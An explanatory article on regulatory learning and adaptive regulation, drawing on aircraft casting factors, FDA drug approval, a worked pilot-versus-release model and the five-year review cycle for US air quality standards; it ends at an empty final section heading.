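# Regulatory learning: how governments build evidence about emerging technologies before rules are fixed

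## What regulatory learning is and why early rules are hard to get right

Regulatory learning is how public authorities find out what a new technology does, and how well their own rules work, in time to change those rules. The authorities may be safety agencies, financial supervisors, ministries or city governments, and the technologies range from medicines to artificial intelligence. Governments need it because they often write the first rules for a technology when they know least about it, and because rules tend to stay in force long after the knowledge behind them is out of date.

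### Extra metal in cast aircraft parts

A foundry casts a metal part by pouring molten metal into a mould and letting it solidify. The process can leave voids inside the part, and X-rays reveal only those above a certain size, so two castings from the same design may differ in strength. American aviation authorities dealt with this uncertainty through a "casting factor", a multiplier on the strength that a cast part must have, on top of the ordinary safety margin. *Casting Factors* (2014), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the history. An early manual set the factor at 2.0 for castings in an aircraft's primary structure. Later rules set a minimum of 1.25 for critical castings, meaning those whose failure could bring down the airplane or seriously injure someone aboard, and the agency carried that figure into its present code in 1964. At a factor of 1.25,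 a fitting that had to bear 100 units of load if forged had to bear 125 if cast, which in practice meant a heavier part.

In 1998 the agency asked an advisory committee to review the rule. The committee replied in July 1999 that casting technology had made "significant progress" and that the extra weight was often enough to push manufacturers towards more expensive processes (FAA, *Task 8*). Its working group proposed a factor of 1.0, meaning no extra strength, for manufacturers who kept their process under tight control. The agency published its formal proposal in March 2013 and the final rule in October 2014 (Federal Register, 2014), fifteen years after the recommendation and after European regulators had already adopted the change.

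Granger Morgan, a scholar of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, told a London conference in January 2016 that regulators had required extra metal in aircraft castings when they understood casting poorly, and still required it although they now understood it well. The International Risk Governance Council recorded his account in *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016). It was already out of date for large airliners, whose makers have had the option of a casting factor of 1.0, meaning no extra metal, since December 2014. It still holds for small helicopters, since the US rule (eCFR, *§ 27.621 Casting factors*) kept the 1.25 minimum for critical castings as of June 2026.

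Morgan's main concern was 3-D printed metal, where a similar blanket requirement for extra material would cancel many of the benefits of printing. *When risks cannot be seen* (Bonnín Roca, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2017) describes metal printing for commercial aircraft as an immature process with many sources of uncertainty. Casting was once in roughly the same position. Requiring extra metal was sensible when little was known about castings, but the rule did not require anyone to check, ten or twenty years later, whether that was still the case.

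### Learning about the technology and learning about the rule

The most widely usable definition comes from the European Commission's staff working document *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023). Regulatory learning occurs whenever regulators gain insight into the risks and opportunities of an emerging technology, and into gaps or deficiencies in the rules and supervision that apply to it. The learning can be top-down, when an authority sets out to gather the evidence it needs to propose a new or revised measure. For example, a transport ministry might commission trials because it suspects a braking standard is obsolete. It can also be bottom-up, when an authority draws lessons from whatever innovators are trying in a space set aside for experiment, such as a financial supervisor learning from a start-up whose product fits no existing licence.

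The definition covers learning about the technology and learning about the rule, and an authority can be good at one while neglecting the other. In the casting case, learning about the technology meant finding out how much strength varies from one casting to the next and which flaws an inspector can detect. Learning about the rule meant finding out how much weight the factor added, how many manufacturers gave up casting because of it, and whether parts would fail without it. Researchers can answer the questions about the technology in a laboratory, but to answer those about the rule, someone has to study what firms do once it binds them, including how they get around it. Morgan suggested using "red teams" to look for ways to game a draft rule before it takes effect.

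Governments could do more of this. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* (2025) describes a "regulate-and-forget" mindset among regulators and reports that, in OECD member countries, evaluation of rules after adoption still lags behind the other regulatory management tools.

The Commission's definition is also broad, because insight counts as learning even if no rule changes. By that standard, the casting working group had finished learning in 1999. An authority can also change a rule without finding out how the old one had worked.

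### The Collingridge dilemma

In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of why regulation is hard to time. He argued that governments can still steer a young technology but know too little about the damage it may do to justify stepping in. Once the damage is plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

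Regulators know little early and meet resistance late because both evidence and opposition grow as a technology spreads. Many effects appear only when people make the technology in quantity, sell it and arrange their lives around it. No one could have learned much about smog from a few hundred cars. But that spread also creates factories, jobs, habits and owners with a stake in leaving things as they are. An agency that needs solid evidence before it may act has good reason to wait, and the industry gains political strength in the meantime.

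Experience refutes the dilemma taken literally, which implies that societies can never control technology well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the tension is real but much less disabling than its starkest form suggests, for reasons that differ by type of case. New technologies often carry old hazards. A new engine, for example, still emits gases whose effects chemists and doctors already know. Nuclear power and civil aviation have risks that are hard to calculate, yet they have stayed comparatively safe because competent organisations run them with several layers of protection against any one failure. The hard cases are hazards with a newly discovered cause, harms that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities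 are broad and poorly defined. Even where control succeeded, it tended to arrive late. Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments made them cut emissions, and such a delay is tolerable only where the damage is gradual and reversible.

Read this way, the dilemma helps predict which technologies will be hard to regulate. Collingridge also proposed remedies, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with them. The remedies include keeping several technical options open, preferring systems made of many small units to a few very large ones, and choosing courses of action that are easy to correct while continually searching for errors. The casting factor was hard to correct.

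### The pacing problem

Collingridge's difficulty is that regulators know too little. The legal scholar Gary Marchant describes a different one, now called the "pacing problem", in which regulation moves too slowly to keep up with technology. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, eds., 2011), he argues that computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts in the United States have become slower. As a result, some technologies are governed by obsolete rules and others by hardly any.

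Marchant adds that lawmakers often write laws as though circumstances will not change. For example, the US Congress tied a set of clean-air requirements to the ozone standard then in force without allowing for a new one, although the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit the standard periodically. Any revision would make the requirements absurd as written.

The two problems can occur separately. A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because its members would not know what to put in the law. The pacing problem would remain even if everyone knew exactly what a technology did, wherever changing a rule took a decade. The casting factor is an almost pure case of the pacing problem, because the agency had the legal power throughout and the knowledge by 1999. In this case, slow law kept a restriction in place after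 its justification had weakened, though the pacing problem is often described as if slow law always left the public unprotected.

Andrew Askland, who wrote the introduction to the volume, rejects one reply to Marchant, that law can safely ignore a technology until products approach the market. Officials who start late must learn everything at once, which delays the product, and by then other systems may depend so heavily on the technology's design that nobody can change it.

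Faster rulemaking has drawbacks too. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, notes that regulating too early can deter the investment a technology needs, while regulating too late can strand investments firms have already made. At the London conference, Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed that firms value predictability and suspect that revisions will only tighten a rule. Regulators are also reluctant to reopen standards they fought hard to establish. Planned adaptation is a response to these concerns. An authority commits in advance to review a rule and to produce new evidence for the review, so that firms at least know when the rule may change.

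*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a paper from George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, identifies two difficulties besides scarce information and constant change. Emerging technologies may carry a small chance of extreme outcomes, good or bad, which ordinary experience will not reveal beforehand. People also react to the rule itself, so their conduct may differ from what officials studied when drafting it.

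### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who must decide on incomplete evidence can allow something harmful or block something useful. The European Commission calls these risks under-regulation and over-regulation. The contrast is clearest with medicines, because an agency must approve a drug before anyone may sell it.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* compares two errors the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make. When the agency allows a harmful drug, doctors can identify the people it injured, and the injuries lead to a withdrawal, so the error tends to correct itself. When the agency blocks a useful drug, the people it would have saved die of the disease they already had, and nobody can identify them. This error does not correct itself, because a drug that no one takes generates no further evidence. The argument comes from FDA critics who want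 faster approvals and chose their emphasis accordingly, but its logic does not depend on their politics.

The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) find that the FDA places "inordinate emphasis" on errors of commission, such as approving a harmful drug, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. They also argue that the agency is too averse to uncertain risks. Suppose two drugs each carry an expected risk of serious harm of 1 in 1,000. For one drug, that figure is well established. For the other, the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 1,000. The first patients face the same expected risk with either drug, but early use of the uncertain one will show which figure is right. The agency can then keep the drug if it is safe or withdraw it if it is dangerous, which benefits every later patient. The uncertain drug is therefore the better choice, provided that somebody collects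 the data and the agency can reverse its decision.

The victims of too little regulation may be just as hard to find as the victims of blocked products when products go on sale without permission and the harm resembles ordinary misfortune. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that in environmental cases, the benefits of an innovation are typically concrete and immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and diffuse. Trans fats are an example from food, since someone with heart disease cannot tell whether trans fat caused it. Oye listed the slow move from research on trans fats' harms to regulation among the failures of adaptation, along with the thalidomide crisis and the lack of early access to HIV and cancer treatments. The victims of blocked products are therefore the less visible ones chiefly where an agency must give permission first and a bad product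 causes distinctive injuries.

### Ways of gathering the evidence

Authorities have several tools for reducing these errors, and the names are easy to confuse. The descriptions of sandboxes, testbeds and living labs below come from the European Commission's document.

| Tool | What it is | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | A scheme, limited in time and scope, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed | How a product behaves with real customers, and where existing rules fit it badly |
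| Testbed | A dedicated environment for developing and testing a technology, usually with no direct link to regulation | Technical requirements and performance |
| Living lab | A trial in a real or near-real setting in which citizens help to design the product | Effects on users and society, and whether people will accept it |
| Waiver | A temporary, conditional release from a legal requirement | What happens when the requirement does not apply |
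| Impact assessment | An estimate, before a government adopts a rule, of its costs, benefits and side effects | What officials expect the rule to do |
| Retrospective review | An assessment of how an existing rule has performed since it took effect | Whether those expectations held |

A sandbox must involve a regulator, but it need not waive any rules; some offer firms only advice on how the law applies to them. Where a sandbox in the European Union does relax legislation, the regulator needs a legal basis, usually an "experimentation clause" that permits flexibility case by case. Testbeds and living labs can run without a regulator, and their findings affect a rule only if someone takes them to the people who write it.

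### Four questions

Four questions help compare attempts at regulatory learning, from air quality standards to advanced AI models: what evidence was gathered, who gathered it, what it could and could not show, and whether any rule changed because of it.

For castings, the evidence concerned how uniform the metal could be. Regulators assembled it with American, European and Canadian manufacturers, who stood to gain from lighter and cheaper parts. It could show that a tightly controlled foundry makes parts about as consistent as wrought metal, which is rolled or extruded. To demonstrate this under current FAA guidance, a foundry typically samples at least ten melts, and the spread in breaking strength should usually be no more than 3.5 per cent of the average. The evidence could not show that ordinary castings deserve the same trust, and they still carry the higher factor.

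One commenter on the 2013 proposal accepted that foundries had improved but thought no critical casting was good enough for a factor below 1.25, citing defects such as porosity and hot tears. The agency still allowed a lower factor, relying on conditions that include inspecting the whole surface of every such casting. The rule changed only partly because of the evidence. The Federal Register notice cites the quality that the new controls ensure, but it gives the purpose of the rulemaking as removing differences between American and European standards.

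## Choosing regulatory instruments that can change as evidence arrives

The casting rule had no review date, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the extra metal was still necessary. A government can set a review date and assign that responsibility when it first writes a rule. Lori Bennear, an economist at Duke University, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor there, have developed a framework for this in which regulation is a series of decisions. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, adds that a one-time decision makes disputes more intense, because each side sees it as the only chance to win.

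### Seven instruments

Wiener presented the framework at Harvard in February 2019, and the seminar notice, Harvard Kennedy School's *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), lists seven instruments.

Changing rules after a crisis takes the least preparation. An oil spill or a bank failure exposes a gap in the rules, and officials close it. Wiener proposes adding standing safety boards to learn from disasters, and more closely studying near misses, which provide similar evidence without the harm. In the notes to *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (2017), Wiener warns that hasty reactions without careful learning can lead to unwise rules.

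Learning from variation means comparing people, firms or places that are already subject to different rules. In *Regulatory Trial and Error*, published in The Regulatory Review, Reeve Bull gives the example of a regulation that exempts firms with annual revenue below $100 million. Firms with revenue of $99 million and $101 million are nearly identical, except that only the larger ones must comply, so a consistent difference in outcomes between them probably comes from the rule.

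An experiment creates the variation deliberately, ideally by random assignment, so that other influences spread evenly across the groups. Suppose an agency is deciding whether employers should enrol workers in a retirement plan automatically or let them sign up themselves. Some large employers could volunteer to assign workers to one arrangement or the other at random, and the agency could see which produces more saving before writing a rule for everyone.

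That example comes from ACUS's *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017), a formal recommendation to federal agencies that explains how both methods can mislead. Accidents may fall after a safety rule takes effect because the industry changed its machinery at the same time for other reasons. Firms that adopt a practice voluntarily may differ from those that would adopt it only under a mandate. Randomising removes these problems but creates others. Firms that know they are in an experiment may behave strategically, and some members of the public get less protection than others. Firms may also spend heavily on equipment that the agency later decides not to require, and treating similar parties differently can invite a legal challenge. ACUS concluded that agencies should randomise only where appropriate and otherwise make more use of differences that already exist.

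The recommendation also covers when agencies can gather evidence. Before adopting a rule, an agency can run pilot programmes or study what individual states have tried. It can write the rule as a federal minimum that states may exceed, and later compare firms on either side of a state border. Once the rule is in force, it can grant a firm a waiver on condition that the firm tries a specified alternative, and then compare the two approaches. These methods all require data, but the Paperwork Reduction Act restricts American agencies from surveying ten or more parties.

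A retrospective review ideally compares a rule's results with what would probably have happened without it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reviewed its rule on ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise equipment, and found that manufacturers had begun building ventilation and purge controls into new sterilisers, so those machines met the exposure limit without costly add-on equipment. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, note that every US president since the 1970s has sought such reviews, but agencies have produced them only in occasional bursts. Reviews take staff away from work that Congress or a new president wants, and they can embarrass the officials who made the original forecasts. Bull also blames the "Ikea effect", people's tendency to overvalue things they have made themselves.

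Under periodic review, agencies reassess rules repeatedly on a schedule. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Bennear and Wiener count at least 20 American statutes that require review at fixed intervals, and at least 20 more that call for it "periodically" or "from time to time".

Under adaptive licensing, an agency lets a limited group use a product, studies the results and then decides whether to let more people use it. Wiener gives new drugs and vehicles as examples.

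*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) found that planned adaptation, also called planned adaptive regulation, was rare in the United States.

Agencies can combine these instruments. The US Department of Transportation monitors requests for waivers and exemptions and uses them to choose which rules to review, because a growing number of requests suggests that a rule no longer fits current technology.

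### How often, how widely, who decides, and what triggers a change

Whichever instrument a government picks, it has to decide how often to review the rule. Bennear and Wiener argue for shorter intervals where conditions change quickly and a review is likely to produce a lot of new information, and longer ones where reviews are expensive or many people have made plans around the rule. They also suggest that agencies collect data continuously and bring a review forward if complaints or waivers mount up.

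The scope of a review matters as much as its timing. Reviewers who ask only whether a rule reduced the harm it was aimed at can miss harms it caused elsewhere. Airbags saved adults and killed some children, so regulators who counted only the adults would have reported a success. Counting the children as well made it possible to look for a way to protect both groups, which was to put children in the back seat and fit airbags that adjust how they inflate. Wiener treats a serious side effect as an important reason in itself to revise a rule. Reviews can also be too narrow if they look at only one rule at a time. No agency that Bennear and Wiener interviewed could give an example of a periodic review that compared the design of several rules to find out which kind works best.

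Agencies also differ over who should conduct reviews. At the US Environmental Protection Agency, the same staff follow the science on air pollutants from one review to the next, which keeps their knowledge current. OSHA gives the review to a different office from the one that made the original analysis, which the agency thinks makes it more objective. Agencies have little evidence about which approach works better. For some programmes, the legislature decides whether they continue. Programmes under the US Farm Bill may end if Congress does not renew them, so the Department of Agriculture puts considerable effort into reviewing them.

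The last choice is whether a rule changes automatically or only when an official decides that it should. *Regulating into Uncertainty*, by the legal scholars Hurwitz and Manne, borrows an example of automatic change from the economist Israel Kirzner, in which traffic lights reset their timing every night according to the traffic recorded that day. On the first day the timing is poor, and some drivers wait at empty junctions. The record of those waits is then used to improve the timing for the next day, without anyone having to decide on the change.

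Automatic adjustment suits traffic lights because engineers can easily measure waiting time and nearly everyone wants to wait less. For most technologies, the legislature would have to choose a measure years ahead, when it knows least about which harms will matter, and firms would have an incentive to manipulate it. Hurwitz and Manne also expect legal trouble, since a rule that changes with future events may raise due process concerns. Still, an essay in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, urges legislators to pass contingent AI laws now, with different provisions taking effect depending on what AI turns out to do. The legislature would then not need to vote again after the industry had grown rich enough to influence it.

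### A worked example: release, pilot or ban

The value of a pilot depends heavily on whether the regulator will act on what it learns. Suppose a new technology has a 0.3 chance of being harmful. In each of two periods, society gains 100 from full release if the technology is benign and loses 300 if it is harmful. A ban yields 0 and produces no evidence. On average, one period of full release is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, and a pilot at one tenth of the scale is worth −2.

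By the end of the first period, either a pilot or a full release shows whether the product is harmful or benign. The regulator then acts on this evidence with probability *q*, which depends on obstacles such as staff shortages, a lack of legal power or industry pressure. Acting means withdrawing a harmful product after a full release, or fully releasing a benign one after a pilot. If the regulator fails to act, a released product stays on the market and a pilot ends.

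Full release therefore loses 20 on average in the first period. It loses another 20 in the second if the regulator does nothing, but withdrawing a harmful product avoids an average loss of 0.3 × 300 = 90, so the total value is −40 + 90*q*. The pilot loses 2 in the first period. If the regulator acts, the pilot leads to a full release worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average in the second, so its total value is −2 + 70*q*. If the chance of harm is only 0.1, the totals are 120 + 30*q* for full release and 6 + 90*q* for the pilot.

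| Chance of harm | Option | Regulator never acts (*q* = 0) | Acts half the time (*q* = 0.5) | Always acts (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Full release | −40 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.3 | Pilot | −2 | 33 | 68 |
| 0.3 | Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Full release | 120 | 135 | 150 |
| 0.1 | Pilot | 6 | 51 | 96 |
| 0.1 | Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the higher chance of harm, the pilot beats full release at every value of *q*. A ban is best if the regulator never acts, but the pilot beats a ban once *q* exceeds about 0.03, while full release does so only when *q* is above 0.44. At the lower chance of harm, full release is best at every value of *q*, because the pilot gives up nine tenths of the first period's gain and then depends on the regulator to expand the pilot.

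A pilot and full release are equally good when the chance of harm is 0.25, where one period of full release has an expected value of zero. In this model, a pilot is therefore better than full release only if full release has a negative expected value on present evidence. Regulators who insist on a pilot for every new technology will lose more in benefits than the evidence is worth.

The value of *q* probably also differs between the two options, because withdrawing a released product means taking it away from firms that sell it and people who use it, while expanding a pilot means granting something the firm wants. Withdrawal gets harder with time, as Collingridge warned. *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, a law review article from Vanderbilt, proposes letting American agencies impose moratoria while they experiment, before an industry becomes entrenched. In the example with a 0.3 chance of harm,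 if the regulator has only a 0.2 chance of withdrawing a harmful product but a 0.8 chance of expanding a benign pilot, full release is worth −22 and the pilot 54.

The economists Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani model a richer version of this problem in *Regulation with Experimentation*. In their model, a costly experiment runs before approval, learning can continue at a different speed afterwards, and the product is withdrawn once enough bad news has accumulated.

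The simple version assumes that a pilot reveals every harm, but no pilot would have revealed a harm like smog. The pilot would then earn 10 whether or not the technology was dangerous, and the chance of harm would still be 0.3 afterward. If the regulator took the clean result as proof of safety and released the product, the expected loss in the second period would be 20, for a total of −10, which is worse than a ban. Neither a pilot nor a full release would reveal harms that take decades to develop, such as some cancers.

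The example also assumes that withdrawing a product stops the damage. Suppose instead that the harm done in the first period recurs in the second whatever the regulator does, as with a pollutant that stays in the soil. Full release is then worth −40 however well the regulator responds. The pilot does a tenth of the damage and is worth −11 + 70*q*, so it is still worthwhile if the regulator acts reasonably often. Wiener notes in *Risk Regulation and Future Learning*, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that irreversible harm is the usual argument for restricting first and studying afterwards.

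### Extreme outcomes and people who react

Wiener and Arden Rowell, a law professor at the University of Illinois, address these complications in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, published in September 2026 in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Next Frontier* series. They recommend adaptive regulation as the default because it deals well with the scarce information and continual change common to emerging technologies. They argue that two other common features, the chance of extreme outcomes and people's reactions to the regulation itself, need more than adaptive regulation.

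If a technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90 per cent. Reviewers who find that no catastrophe has happened after ten years have therefore learned very little about the danger. If one does occur, the lesson may come too late to be of use. Wiener argues that risks that could end civilisation are too rare for regulators to learn from experience, and too devastating for anyone to wait for that experience. He considers them the strongest case for taking precautions in advance, but warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another.

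Rowell and Wiener suggest that regulators first specify the extreme outcome they have in mind, whether a benefit or a disaster. They can then work through scenarios of how it might come about, so that the outcome is imaginable before it happens. Scenarios cannot replace data, and officials could spend a great deal preparing for the wrong one.

In Chile, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak ran a randomised trial, reported in *Slippery Fish*, in which officials audited vendors who were selling fish illegally and mystery shoppers tracked the vendors every day. Predictable audits worked less well, and so, surprisingly, did very frequent ones, because the vendors learned to exploit loopholes. A consumer information campaign was almost as cost-effective and needed no complicated policing. A government that had judged the audits on their first few weeks could easily have overrated them.

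Rowell and Wiener recommend that regulators plan to cope with a technology, as well as to prevent its harms, when the technology or the people who run it may evade a rule or rally opposition to the rule. In the Chilean case, consumers who can recognise illegal fish provide some protection even when the inspectors fail.

### The case for leaving rules alone

Firms also react to rules that do not yet exist, which is the basis of the main objection to adaptive regulation. A company deciding whether to build a factory needs some idea of which rules will apply over the factory's life. Bull points out that the rule of law rests partly on people's ability to plan, and cites the legal scholar Aaron Nielson, who argues that some regulatory "ossification" is useful. Instability can also harm members of the public who have come to rely on a protection that a later review removes. Bennear and Wiener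 concede that the prospect of a review may even encourage firms to resist complying, in the hope that the agency will relax the rule.

Expected policy changes can affect behaviour long before they happen. A government can limit pollution with a tax, which fixes the price of polluting, or with tradable permits, which fix the amount. In 1974 Martin Weitzman showed that when officials must set a policy before they know what the costs will be, the better choice depends on how steeply the costs and benefits of cutting pollution rise. In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2019), William Pizer and Brian Prest asked what happens if the government updates its policy later and firms can trade permits across time. A firm that expects a tighter limit next year will buy permits now and keep them. This raises today's price, so other firms cut their pollution before the rule changes.

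If firms predict the revisions accurately and the government makes them well, permits can produce the best possible outcome. A tax cannot, because it has no such link between one period and the next. If firms guess wrongly or the government sets policy badly, a tax becomes more attractive again.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, had already found a more general flaw in making each decision afresh. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain but would put up flood defences once houses were there. People who foresee this build the houses. The government makes a sensible decision at each point and still gets the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though it knows exactly what its actions will do. An agency that can reopen a rule at any time faces the same kind of pressure. A firm that delays compliance may hope the agency will relent because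 catching up would be expensive.

A published schedule answers part of this objection, because a firm can plan an investment around the review date and has little reason to lobby for a reprieve before then. Bennear and Wiener also think that a promised review can break a deadlock, because parties who dislike a new rule will have another chance to contest it. An agency can publish its review dates and still keep its inspections unannounced, which would avoid the problem with the Chilean vendors, who learned to predict when inspectors would come.

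The stability objection would also be stronger if governments revised their rules often, but *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) points out that institutions tend to leave them alone. Bennear and Wiener do not want periodic review for every rule. ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), which drew on their report, leaves agencies to consider which rules need a review plan beyond those a statute already covers.

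Most evidence on how well review schedules work comes from interviews in which staff at a handful of agencies described their own work. They told Bennear and Wiener that reviews happen more reliably when a statute sets a number of years, and petitioners can sometimes enforce such a deadline in court. A deadline alone does not guarantee a useful review. American law requires agencies to review, within ten years, rules that weigh heavily on small businesses, but some interviewees called these reviews a box-ticking exercise, and none named them as a main cause of better regulation. Staff thought reviews were effective when a standing team and an expert committee kept gathering evidence between deadlines. Nobody has worked out how long the interval between reviews should be, and the statutes that set it at five, eight or ten years seldom give a reason.

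## US air quality standards: a review every five years, required by law

The programme that sets limits on air pollution comes closest among American programmes to combining a legal deadline, a standing staff and an expert committee. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards for six common pollutants, including ozone, lead and particulate matter, the tiny airborne particles found in smoke, soot and dust. The main standards must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review the science and the standards thoroughly every five years, beginning in 1980. According to McCray and colleagues, legislators added this requirement as a last-minute detail while reconciling the House and Senate bills.

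### The review cycle

EPA's *Overview of the Environmental Protection Agency's Process* (2024) describes the four parts of a standard. The indicator is the substance that monitors measure, the averaging time is the period over which they measure it, the form is the statistic calculated from the readings, and the level is the maximum allowed value of that statistic. The annual standard for fine particles, for example, covers particles up to 2.5 micrometres across and limits the three-year average of annual means to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Reviewers can change any of the four parts, so they can correct what a standard measures as well as its numerical limit.

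A review begins with a public call for studies. EPA staff go back to the uncertainties and data gaps that the previous review listed, and plan the new one around them. They then write up to three documents:

- The science assessment gathers and weighs the research on what the pollutant does to people.
- The risk and exposure assessment, which staff skip if they have too little new information to justify one, estimates the harm that would remain if the air just met the present standard or a possible alternative.
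- The policy assessment explains what the evidence implies for the present standard and which alternatives the head of the agency, called the Administrator, could reasonably consider.

An outside body, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, comments on the drafts in public meetings and advises whether to change the standard. It has seven members, who must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. A larger panel of specialists in the pollutant usually helps. The Administrator then publishes a proposed decision, takes public comments for typically 45 to 90 days, and makes a final decision. The Administrator may reject the committee's advice but must explain why.

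### Why scientists do not choose the number

In the process the EPA described in 2024, its research office wrote the science assessment and its air office, which runs the pollution control programme, wrote the policy assessment. McCray and colleagues see this division of work as an attempt to protect the interpretation of the evidence from pressures on the decision.

The separation also reflects the limits of the evidence. Particulate matter has no known safe threshold, and the US Supreme Court has described it as harmful at any concentration above zero. Studies can estimate how risk rises with concentration, but they cannot determine what level of protection is "requisite", the Act's term, which the EPA interprets as sufficient but not more than necessary. The Act leaves the Administrator to decide how much risk to accept. For many years, the advisory committee marked the boundary between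 its role and the Administrator's by sending a "closure letter" once it was satisfied with the science and policy documents, and then withdrawing (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

The Administrator may not consider costs when setting a standard, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001. States consider costs later, when they decide how to meet the standard.

The policy assessment connects the science to the Administrator's decision, and administrations have disagreed over who should write it. EPA's *Historical Information on the NAAQS Review Process* records that in 2009 Administrator Lisa Jackson brought back a staff-written document to replace a formal notice of a possible rule. A staff document lets the public see which options the agency's analysts think the science supports before the Administrator chooses one.

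### From total suspended particles to 2.5 micrometres

The particulate standard has changed more than its number.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1971 | First standard, covering total suspended particles of all sizes |
| 1987 | Standard changed to particles up to 10 micrometres across (PM10) |
| 1997 | Standard added for particles up to 2.5 micrometres (PM2.5), with an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre |
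| 2006 | Annual PM10 limit dropped and PM2.5 rules tightened, with the annual limit still 15 |
| 2013 | Annual PM2.5 limit lowered to 12 |
| 2020 | Limit of 12 kept |
| 2024 | Limit lowered to 9 |

Regulators began with visible black smoke, then moved to smaller particles as studies linked these more strongly to illness and death. Petersen, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2006), in *Anticipation and Adaptation in Particulate Matter Policy*, note that the 1987 decision relied partly on new analyses of the London fogs of the 1950s. From the 1990s, most of the influential evidence came from American cohort studies, which follow large groups of people over time.

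Congress gave the EPA considerably more money for particulate research than the agency had requested. The National Research Council, an independent scientific body, guided a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews and advised on how to divide the money so that it went to the gaps that mattered most for the standard. McCray and colleagues argue that a scheduled review makes such research worth funding, because few people will pay to study a question that officials regard as closed.

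The potential benefits were large. The White House budget office attributed about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation to Clean Air Act rules, and one analyst attributed 90 per cent of that share to particulate control. Together, these very uncertain estimates imply that particulate control accounted for roughly two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation.

The research showed that people exposed to more fine particles have worse health, but not how the particles cause harm or which of them are most dangerous. Sulphate and soot particles of the same weight count equally towards the limit. Petersen and colleagues add that European and American regulators used the same body of science, yet Europe adopted each new type of standard about nine years later. They suggest several reasons, including the American ban on considering costs and doubts about whether American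 studies applied to Europeans.

### Five programmes out of thirty-two

McCray and colleagues wanted to know how often American agencies revise old rules in light of new knowledge. They started with a 1992 order from President George H. W. Bush that gave agencies 90 days to find rules worth removing. They found only eleven initiatives in a summary of reports from nearly 40 agencies. Lawyers and officials pointed them to twelve more, and nine government-wide measures brought the total to 32.

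The researchers then checked whether each initiative had taken place and had changed the substance of rules, which eliminated more than half. Six of those eliminated were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and nobody could confirm that an agency had kept them. To count as planned adaptation, the remaining initiatives also needed both a promised review and new evidence to inform it.

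A few initiatives failed because agencies changed or dropped rules without trying to find out how those rules had worked. McCray and colleagues call this changing without learning. A 90-day order to remove burdensome rules encourages it, since hardly anyone can measure a rule's effects in three months.

In several other cases, agencies learned about their rules but did not change them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had an active programme that measured the effects of its past safety rules and published a series of reports. But none of the agency staff the researchers interviewed knew of a rule that had been adjusted because of the reports.

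The five remaining programmes covered air quality standards, aviation safety, drug safety after approval, and nutrition guidelines for people and for animals. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and sends the regulator recommendations for change. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. The nutrition programmes show that planned adaptation can decline. Reviews of human nutrient levels took place about every five years, but became occasional after the core funding ended in 1995.

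The survey was preliminary and informal, and it may have missed other programmes. Its most useful finding may be that pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies. For example, Congress designed the air quality reviews without a request from the EPA.

### Late reviews and court orders

The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline. The table shows ten years between the decisions of 1987 and 1997 and nine between those of 1997 and 2006. According to Petersen and colleagues, lawsuits by interest groups pushed the agency to meet a deadline each time it revised the particulate standard. McCray and colleagues found that the EPA began several reviews only after a court ordered it to.

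The legal duty still mattered, because without it those groups would have had no deadline to enforce. Some of the resulting reviews tightened standards and others relaxed them. McCray and colleagues also suggest that the science may not move fast enough to require a review every five years.

Attempts to speed up reviews can weaken them. In 2018 the EPA announced steps to finish reviews faster and at the same time disbanded a specialist panel that advised on particular pollutants (Congressional Research Service, *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*, 2020).

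### The 2024 limit and the attempt to withdraw it

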